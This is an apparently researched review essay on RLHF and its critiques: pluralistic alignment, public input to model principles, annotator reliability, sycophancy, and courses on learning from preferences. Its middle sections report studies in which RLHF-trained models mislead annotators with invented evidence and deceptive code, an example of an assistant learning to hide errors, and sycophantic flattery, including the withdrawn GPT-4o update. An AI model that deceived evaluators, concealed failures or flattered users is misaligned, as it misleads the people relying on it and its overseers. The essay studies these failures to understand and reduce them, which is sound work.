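By 2024 the subject had a name, pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen and colleagues, described models that present a range of reasonable answers and models that users can steer towards particular values. Lambert recommended it in Interconnects alongside his own group's paper. NeurIPS hosted a Pluralistic Alignment workshop later that year.

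Another, the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, took place at ICML in Seoul on 11 July 2026. Its announcement, *Pluralistic AI* (2026), invited work from philosophy, machine learning, human-computer interaction, social science and policy. Suggested topics included how to handle disagreement between annotators and what to do when an AI system represents values that some cultural groups find offensive. All nine organisers came from universities, whereas most organisers of the preference-learning workshop in Hawaii did not. The workshop received so many papers that the organisers required each submitting team to supply a reviewer.

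### Personalisation and written principles

If no single reward function suits everyone, a developer can use different ones for different people. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a user's tastes from a handful of choices by treating each user as a mixture of a few common types. In the example with 100 people, 55 would get A and 45 would get B, so everyone would get their first choice.

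Personalisation works less well when the answer one person receives affects others. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that several AI systems with different goals could come into conflict. Halpern and colleagues add that a model fitted to each user may reinforce what the user already believes. Someone also has to decide how far users may adjust a model, and that decision applies to everyone.

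Written principles are the laboratories' other main answer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI model compares answers according to a list of principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and presents it as a reference point that outsiders can criticise. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, considers written rules easier for the public to oversee than the usual methods. A reader can object to a sentence in a constitution much more easily than to 30,000 rankings. However, principles conflict, and someone has to write them. Conitzer and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it chose its first set in a "fairly ad-hoc way".

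### Public input at the laboratories

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on proposed rules on the online platform Polis and added their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a model on the resulting constitution. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's principles and performed equally well on other tasks.

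In OpenAI's comparable project, *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes to the Spec that these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest.

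The 80% is hard to interpret because of several limits, all of which OpenAI lists itself. The reasoning model had already been trained on human preferences, so it may have predicted what people like in addition to what the Spec requires. OpenAI chose the prompts, all participants could read English, and nobody asked them afterwards whether the changes reflected what they meant.

More importantly for social choice theory, the project focused on preferences that participants shared, so it had little need for a voting rule. Where participants disagreed, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone and left the problem to future research. The company also kept the final decision, and said that public input was less likely to change more fundamental rules. Some of its reasons are good. For example, a person judging a single answer about politics has no cause to consider what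 happens if millions of people receive similar answers.

### Someone has to set the default

A company that offers one chatbot to everybody must decide how the chatbot behaves when a user has expressed no preference. OpenAI makes this argument itself. It doubts that one set of behaviours will ever suit everyone and invests in personalisation, but it still wants public input because "the defaults of a model are powerful". On this view, Arrow's theorem does not count against RLHF in particular, because every alternative also has to favour some people over others.

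Social choice researchers largely accept this, but they object that developers chose a rule for combining preferences without knowing it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a policy trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors as optimising such an implicit rule, not the preferences of society. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise treats the task as choosing a defensible way to combine feedback, since there is no single true preference to discover. A company could meet this objection without satisfying every user by stating whose judgements it collected, how it combined them and which groups the result serves badly.

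According to the economics survey, some work on the alternatives, which include personalisation and Nash learning, is still at the preprint stage and far from settled practice. All of these alternatives also assume that people's answers are a fair record of what they want, which other researchers were questioning at the same time.

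## Whether annotators' answers show what people want, 2024 to 2026

Combining people's answers fairly helps little if the answers poorly reflect what people want. On 26 July 2024, ICML hosted a workshop on that problem in Vienna, called Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment. Aadirupa Saha, one of its seven organisers, had helped run the preference-learning workshop in Hawaii a year earlier.

In their overview for ICML (2024), the organisers wrote that RLHF and learning from demonstrations rely on "highly questionable assumptions about the meaning of observed human feedback", such as that people act rationally, give unbiased feedback, and all hold similar opinions. They also wrote that the community had left such assumptions mostly unchallenged. Casper and colleagues had challenged all three in 2023, so this was too strong a claim about the literature, but it was a fairer description of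 practice, since even DPO had kept the Bradley–Terry model unchanged.

In the official listing for the 2024 ICML workshop *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, the organisers invited researchers from computational social choice, behavioural psychology and economics. Their call for papers added operations research and cognitive science, including the study of how much effort people put into decisions.

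A second workshop followed in Vancouver on 18 July 2025. The overview for ICML (2025) repeats the 2024 charge word for word, but the programme had changed. ICML's *Call for Papers* (2025) lists AI-generated feedback as a new topic, and ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* gives the subject as "human (and AI) feedback". In *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin discussed which comparisons to give to people and which to AI annotators, and when preferences are still more useful than verifiable rewards. Judging by their titles, most posters were about training methods and personalisation, and few were about how annotators behave.

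Research on annotators' behaviour supports three complaints. Annotators can misjudge an output, approve of one that does people no good, or answer without having a settled preference. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

### Training a model to convince annotators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models first learned to imitate existing solutions and then trained with PPO.

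For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Annotators in a pilot study had usually tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with annotators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between annotators.

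Thirty-five of the annotators were native English speakers from Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The other 10 were computing or electronics students who knew Python. Annotators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, could run their own tests on the programs, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

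| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

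The models barely improved at either task. In the first row, the annotators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Between 71% and 90% of annotators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Lack of effort does not explain it either, because annotators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540.

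After RLHF, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and stuck to one argument, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests that annotators tried. Before RLHF, its incorrect programs had usually failed an annotator's first test.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model directly for correctness, it got better at the task and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, had caused the model to mislead people.

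The study covers two tasks and small models, and its annotators worked under time limits. Reading a whole passage in three minutes would mean reading 28 tokens a second, so the results apply to annotators who cannot check everything. This situation is common; voters on sites such as Chatbot Arena may spend only about a minute on a judgement.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a benchmark called Marketplace. After RLHF, the share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

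### When part of the work is out of sight

The annotators in these experiments could have checked everything if they had had enough time. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when annotators cannot, for example because a chatbot reads web pages that its user never sees.

In their model, s is everything that happened and o(s) is the part the annotator sees. The annotator guesses the rest. B(s′ | o) is the probability the annotator gives to the history s′ after seeing o, and G(s′) is how good that history really is. RLHF then learns how good things look:

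$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

In a simplified version of their main example, an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and not trying is worth 0. If the assistant hides the message, a failure is worth −6, because the user cannot fix a problem they don't know about.

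An assistant that shows its errors averages 0.5 points, and the user rates it correctly. An assistant that hides them averages 0, but a user who sees no message cannot tell a hidden failure from an installation that the assistant never attempted. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure when no message appears, they value that outcome at −0.6 points and estimate that the assistant averages 2.7. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, and would do so unless the user put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

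Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe a failure called overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, if users tend to assume that a silent assistant is idle, it learns to fill the log with details they would rather not see.

They proved that at least one of these failures must occur under certain conditions. Let J(π) be the average true value of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average apparent value. Let Ē⁺ be the average amount by which annotators overestimate it, and Ē⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

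$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^{+}(\pi)-\bar E^{-}(\pi)$$

If the policy that looks best to annotators isn't the best one, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so annotators overestimate this policy more or underestimate it less. More overestimation is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J is overjustification. The proof requires that what happened fully determines what annotators see. It also applies to DPO.

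Developers don't know exactly what real annotators believe, but a developer who did could account for those beliefs when interpreting their feedback. In four simulated tests, a version of RLHF with this knowledge found the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the remaining test, outcomes of different value looked identical to the annotator, so no amount of feedback could distinguish them.

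### Experts and AI judges

One reply is that developers should use better judges. Wen and colleagues' annotators already had relevant experience, but the study did not compare people of different ability, so it cannot show how much judges with more expertise would help. More time clearly helps. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the benchmark's correct answers to the reading questions, but this process is too expensive for most training data.

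AI systems could also help people judge answers by criticising them, writing tests for programs or debating each other. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tried these methods on errors that RLHF has made more convincing. They did test one automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had spotted faulty programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with ordinary RLHF.

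AI judges can also replace people altogether. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifteen language models to choose between two answers, then politely told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, but some relied on their earlier written reasoning to notice the error. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 1.5% of the time when its reasoning was still in the conversation, and 51.7% of the time when it had given only its choice. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, the typical model did so 91% of the time.

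These figures are evidence against the idea that an AI judge's preferences are more stable than a person's. They are not error rates for AI labels, because labelling does not normally involve arguing with the judge. The experiment that rewarded correctness suggests that automatic checks avoid the problem when a right answer exists, but many chatbot requests have no right answer.

### Approval and benefit

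People can understand an answer and still prefer one that is bad for them. Researchers have mainly studied this through sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often backed down when a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

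To see whether annotators were the cause, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. They used these features to predict which answer the annotator preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

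Agreement is not always a fault, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separated justified agreement from unjustified agreement. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. In a test, its grades matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of items.

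| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The exceptions varied by dataset. When users made unsound moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. These results count against the simple explanation that RLHF makes models flatter users because people like flattery.

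A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees with it with probability p. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores Δ points more than every answer that corrects the user. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy then agrees with probability

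$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}+1-p}$$

If annotators prefer the answer that agrees with the user in 55% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, training on this gap raises a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 65%, but a rate of 0.1% rises to only 0.7%. A model that is confident of the facts is therefore less likely to learn to agree with a user who is wrong.

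Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

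They propose subtracting points from answers that agree with a user who is wrong, just enough to keep agreement from rising above the reference model's rate. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and they did not test the full method.

None of this directly shows that people are worse off, but *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) comes closer. Participants discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

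### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

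OpenAI also relied too heavily on users' approval when it decided to release the update. A small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the company's automatic tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the measurements look good.

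This is the best-known case of a product giving users answers they approved of but that did not benefit them, but it is not a clean test of RLHF. OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, with no experiment to separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Thumbs ratings also differ from comparisons made by paid annotators following instructions. OpenAI did not describe the main reward signal, so outsiders cannot tell whether annotators' judgements had been helping to limit sycophancy.

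The episode supports the case for experts, since the testers noticed something that the users' ratings did not show, although none of them identified it as sycophancy. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that may not be enough. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people were more inclined to return to the sycophantic model, so a company that counted returning users as satisfied would also have chosen it.

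Better instructions are another possible remedy. The differences between the three datasets in Meta's study suggest that how developers collect judgements matters, but the datasets also differ in prompts, models and annotators, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to reward agreement when they judge answers to their own prompts. The large gap on Chatbot Arena is consistent with this, but they have not tested it.

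AI judges that follow written criteria can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. They trained a small model with criteria that emphasised these values and, for comparison, with criteria that played them down. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values chosen at random had no consistent effect, so the risk comes from particular criteria rather than from AI judging as a whole.

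### Answers without a settled preference

Annotators who are neither misled nor flattered may still have no real opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same survey question months apart, their answers on several political issues had little to do with each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators' answers can have the same problem, and that developers should check for it before deciding how to combine the answers. They describe a spectrum from answers that carry no information about a person's values to answers that carry a great deal:

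| Type of answer | What lies behind it | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the person answers because the task requires it | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misreading of the task, or a fault in its design | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
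| Genuine preference | A real view, though not always a firm one | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets. The first was PRISM, in which Kirk and colleagues had people rate chatbots' answers on a slider. Ghafouri's team found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two very similar items. In 136 of them, about 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The team classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

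In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers compared 100 annotators' ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. In three of the pairs, the two prompts meant the same thing in different words, yet an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

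The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

This is good evidence that some ratings are unstable, but weaker evidence about RLHF as developers practise it. The 44 cases are a selection of inconsistent answers, so they do not show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. RLHF usually trains on comparisons, and a person can rate a reply 50 one day and 100 another while preferring it to the alternatives both times. In PRISM, those alternatives may have affected the score.

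The 18.6% has another possible explanation. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent annotators may remove people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

Wu tested whether people notice when their choice between two chatbot answers is switched. Fifty people recruited through the website Prolific chose between pairs of answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Psychologists call this choice blindness and have also found it when people choose between faces.

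The 91% result casts doubt on a common check, asking annotators to explain their choices, since people can explain a choice they never made. It is not an error rate for RLHF data, because training uses the original choice and ordinary annotation systems don't swap answers. The participants also saw only one answer on the second page, and some may have forgotten the other one or decided not to complain.

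### What more data can average out

Developers can reply that individual answers need not be reliable if there are enough of them, which is true when the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the choices. AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators illustrated this.

Wu measured how much label noise reward models can tolerate by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in Anthropic's data. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the two answers' scores for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 33% did the same for a model with 2 billion. The models' accuracy in picking the preferred answer changed much less, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the damage. With half the labels swapped, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, although the reward model's own scores kept rising.

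Errors did more harm when they fell on close decisions. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did almost as much damage to the smaller model as randomly swapping half of all labels. Reversing the same number of clear-cut pairs did much less damage. Annotators' preferences are probably also weakest on close decisions.

More data does not correct errors that all lean in the same direction. If 55% of annotators favour flattery, a developer can estimate that figure to within about 1.6 percentage points from a thousand comparisons and about 0.16 from a hundred thousand, but the larger dataset only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The same applies to hidden mistakes and to wording that sways most people in one direction.

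Better instructions may reduce both kinds of error. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) studied three ways to bring people's choices closer to the model that a training method assumes: showing them the quantities in the model, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. The aim is to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences. Showing people the quantities requires a known reward, which researchers can supply in an experiment but a chatbot's developer does not have. Training can make annotators more consistent without making their answers better reflect what they want, because people can learn to apply a rule they do not care about.

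Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a cheaper first step, which is to show the same annotators a small share of items twice, sometimes reworded. This would reveal which subjects produce unstable answers, but it would miss cases where annotators consistently understand a word such as "helpful" differently from one another.

### Whether preferences are the right target

The philosophical objection applies even to honest, stable answers from people who understand what they are judging. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue against treating preferences as the basis of alignment. They reject four ideas: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, that an AI system serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences, and that it serves many people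 by satisfying their combined preferences.

They argue in part that people form preferences from reasons and values, which a single score leaves out. Some values may not share a common scale. Suppose an annotator cannot say whether a blunt answer or a kind one is better, and still cannot say after someone fixes a small error in the blunt one. If the original answers had equal scores, the corrected blunt answer would have to score higher than the kind one. No set of scores therefore describes this annotator, although being unsure is not obviously irrational.

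People's preferences also adapt to what is available to them, including in oppressive or addictive surroundings, so a system that satisfies their current preferences may be satisfying preferences that those surroundings produced. And some preferences should not be satisfied at all.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard would be that of a good assistant. This standard gives a clear reason to reject sycophancy, since a good assistant corrects a mistake even when the user would rather not hear about it. OpenAI appealed to a standard of this kind after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, pointing out that its Model Spec discourages sycophancy, although OpenAI wrote that document itself.

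They accept that learning a reward from preferences can work for narrow tasks where people will trade one value against another, such as planning a trip or solving homework problems. They also recognise that InstructGPT's annotators were judging how well an answer followed instructions, not reporting everything they wanted from life. Judging an answer this way is already close to judging it by the standards of a role. The disagreement is therefore sharpest over assistants that advise the same person on many subjects for years. Their developers would still need people to judge whether an answer meets the standard, and those people could be misled or unsure of their own view, as annotators are now.

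## Courses and textbooks, 2023 to 2026

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who argued against treating preferences as the basis of alignment, gave a guest lecture in Stanford's course Machine Learning from Human Preferences in October 2024. By then some universities were teaching objections to RLHF along with the method. Their syllabuses show what teachers thought belonged in the subject and how much time they planned for each topic, but not what students learned.

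### Stanford's CS329H

The course, CS329H, ran in autumn 2023. According to its description, researchers in each subfield had largely reinvented methods of learning from preferences without knowing about the others. Stanford University's schedule lists 18 sessions before the final poster session. Students presented seven, guests lectured at seven, three were ordinary lectures, and one was a conversation with researchers in psychology and marketing. Students also wrote the course notes. One group drafted the notes for each session, others commented, and the first group replied in what the schedule calls a rebuttal, much as researchers do when they submit a paper to a conference.

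RLHF for language models took up one session, a guest lecture by Lambert on 29 November. Its readings were the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, OpenAI's first experiments on language models, from 2019, and a new paper on how the method of collecting feedback affects the result. The schedule does not list the InstructGPT paper as a reading. DPO appears only as additional reading for an early lecture on models of choice, alongside a textbook on travel demand. For the last lecture, on open questions, students read the 2017 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning and the survey by Casper and colleagues, published four months earlier.

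A year later, lecturers had taken over most of the teaching, and students had four homework assignments. Stanford University's 2024 schedule includes lectures on social choice and on mechanism design, the study of how to set rules that give people reason to answer honestly, but no session has RLHF in its title. One of the guests was Colin Megill of Polis, the platform Americans had used to vote on principles for Anthropic's chatbot.

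The autumn 2026 version has an introduction, a summary and 16 sessions in five units:

| Unit | Sessions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 3 | The Bradley–Terry model and other models of choice |
| Learning | 6 | Estimating preferences, experimental design, RLHF, DPO, choosing questions for language models |
| Action | 3 | Assistants that are unsure what their user wants, bandits |
| Inversion | 2 | Separating style from substance, bounded rationality |
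| Aggregation | 2 | Impossibility theorems, fairness |

Stanford University now teaches RLHF as one way of estimating preferences, after three sessions on how people choose. In three years, the course's coverage of RLHF grew from a guest lecture near the end to two sessions in the middle, one of them on DPO. Experimental design also gets one session.

The session on experimental design covers a question that OpenAI's recipe left to practice, namely which pairs of outputs are worth showing to an annotator. Statisticians measure how much an observation can be expected to reveal about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. For one Bradley–Terry comparison in which the first output wins with probability p, the information about the gap between the two scores is

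$$I = p(1-p)$$

The formula gives 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0475 for a pair in which one output wins 95% of the time, so the even pair provides about as much information as five lopsided ones. A developer who pays for each comparison should therefore ask mostly about close pairs. But the formula assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true, and annotators' preferences are probably weakest on close pairs, which is also where Wu found that wrong labels do the most harm.

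The unit called Inversion deals with problems of this kind, in which one has to work back from a biased choice to what the person wanted. Style control is a simple case. The usual technique is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for something one does not want to reward, such as length:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r_1 - r_2 + \gamma(\ell_1 - \ell_2)\big)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the lengths in hundreds of words, and γ is the effect of length. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, readers choose the one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time. Then γ is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and an answer that wins 60% of the time against one 100 words shorter gets the same score as the shorter one. Someone still has to decide that length is a bias, because if readers choose longer answers for being more thorough, the correction removes part of what they wanted.

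Half of the 2026 grade comes from a project, and students submit an analysis plan before running any experiments. The rest comes from three closed-book quizzes and two oral exams. An AI also interviews each student for 15 minutes a week, and missing more than two of the eight interviews lowers the grade. Generative AI has made written coursework a poorer test of what a student knows, which probably explains some of the change. The quizzes may also be a sign that the subject has matured, since a teacher can set multiple-choice questions only on material that has settled answers.

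### Courses elsewhere

Scott Niekum's course at UMass Amherst moved from preferences to alignment in general. *CS 690* (2024), titled Human-Centric Machine Learning, spent seven consecutive sessions on preferences and RLHF, including one on open challenges in RLHF and another on improving the assumptions researchers make about people. For each paper, some students took on roles, such as the "archaeologist", who had to find an older paper that had influenced it and a newer one that cited it.

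By spring 2026 the course was called AI Alignment. UMass's *CS 690S* (2026) has four sessions on preferences and RLHF, plus one on AI feedback. The schedule no longer includes the sessions on open challenges in RLHF and on assumptions about people. New sessions cover mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), unlearning, red teaming and deception. Reward hacking has its own session in February, a month before RLHF, so students first see it as a general problem of reinforcement learning. This fits the objection that many of the problems Casper and colleagues listed are not specific to RLHF. Niekum now permits generative AI for everything except the in-class quizzes, and gives this policy as the reason for the quizzes.

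Aadirupa Saha, who had helped organise the workshops in Hawaii and Vienna, taught a course on RLHF theory at the University of Illinois Chicago in autumn 2025. The description of *CS 594* (2025) covers reward misspecification, biased feedback and the tuning of language models. The schedule consists mostly of proofs about bandits and reinforcement learning. It lists dueling bandits for 30 September and PPO for 18 November, and has no session titled RLHF.

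This mathematical training can lead to different conclusions from those for a fixed dataset. One of the first algorithms in the course is the upper confidence bound (UCB), which picks the option with the highest plausible value. In the earlier example of pessimism, one answer had an estimated score of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and a rarely seen one had 1.5, give or take 1.0. The pessimistic policy of Zhu and colleagues chose the first, a cautious approach that suits a system limited to the comparisons it already has. UCB chooses the second because it might be worth 2.5, and if it turns out to be poor, the next round of feedback will show that. This optimism suits a system that can keep asking people for feedback.

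Relative UCB, the version for comparisons, has a guarantee on how quickly the learner closes in on the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. The guarantee does not apply to the cycle of three annotators described earlier, which has no Condorcet winner. Students who take only this course may hear little about populations like that.

Edith Elkind teaches *COMP_SCI 496* at Northwestern University, a seminar for doctoral students on using social choice theory in RLHF. The reading is mostly conference papers published since 2023. When ChatGPT came out, very little had been published on the objections to RLHF that the seminar covers.

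Several German universities have taught the subject too. Every student in Saarland University's *Seminar on Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (winter 2023) had to write reports on the same six papers, including each paper's strengths and weaknesses. Three were the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, the InstructGPT paper and the DPO paper. The other three used language models to help train reinforcement learning agents. None of the six was mainly a critique.

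A seminar at Saarland University in summer 2024 started with PPO and InstructGPT on 7 May and reached DPO a week later. In June and July, students presented critiques of RLHF, including the survey by Casper and colleagues, work on sycophancy, and a paper on whose opinions language models reflect.

Leipzig University (2025) covered RLHF in a general seminar on reinforcement learning, which recommended a standard textbook in the field. One student spoke about learning reward functions from human preferences, and another spoke two weeks later about fine-tuning language models with human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues made a similar distinction between the general problem and its most famous application. In the University of Potsdam's *Project Seminar* (2026), students train language models with DPO, PPO and GRPO on feedback from dialogue games. These algorithms come from RLHF and its successors,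 but the outcome of a game can replace an annotator's opinion.

These are only a few courses, and universities that put their syllabuses online may not be typical. Still, by 2026 a course on RLHF could be a course in statistics, bandit theory, voting or AI safety.

### A textbook about preferences

Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo turned the notes from CS329H into a book, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025). Its seven chapters cover models of choice, estimating preferences, choosing which questions to ask, making decisions, combining different people's preferences, and whose preferences should count.

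A central theme of the first chapter is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, in the form that applies to individual choices rather than Arrow's form for group rankings. This is the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. The Plackett–Luce formula has this property because the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on their two scores.

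The formula can easily fail when users have different preferences. Suppose half of users always want a formal answer and the other half always want a casual one. Offered one of each, they split evenly, so the two answers get equal scores. Now add a second formal answer much like the first. The formula predicts that each of the three answers will get a third of the choices, or 67% for the formal answers combined. But the casual answer keeps its 50%, and the two formal ones get 25% each. The error comes from treating the two groups as one person, not from inconsistent or careless choices by users.

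Truong, Haupt and Koyejo also connect methods that most courses teach separately. They point out that Elo ratings in chess are a form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks one small step at a time, applied to the Bradley–Terry model. After a single comparison in which w beats l, the step is

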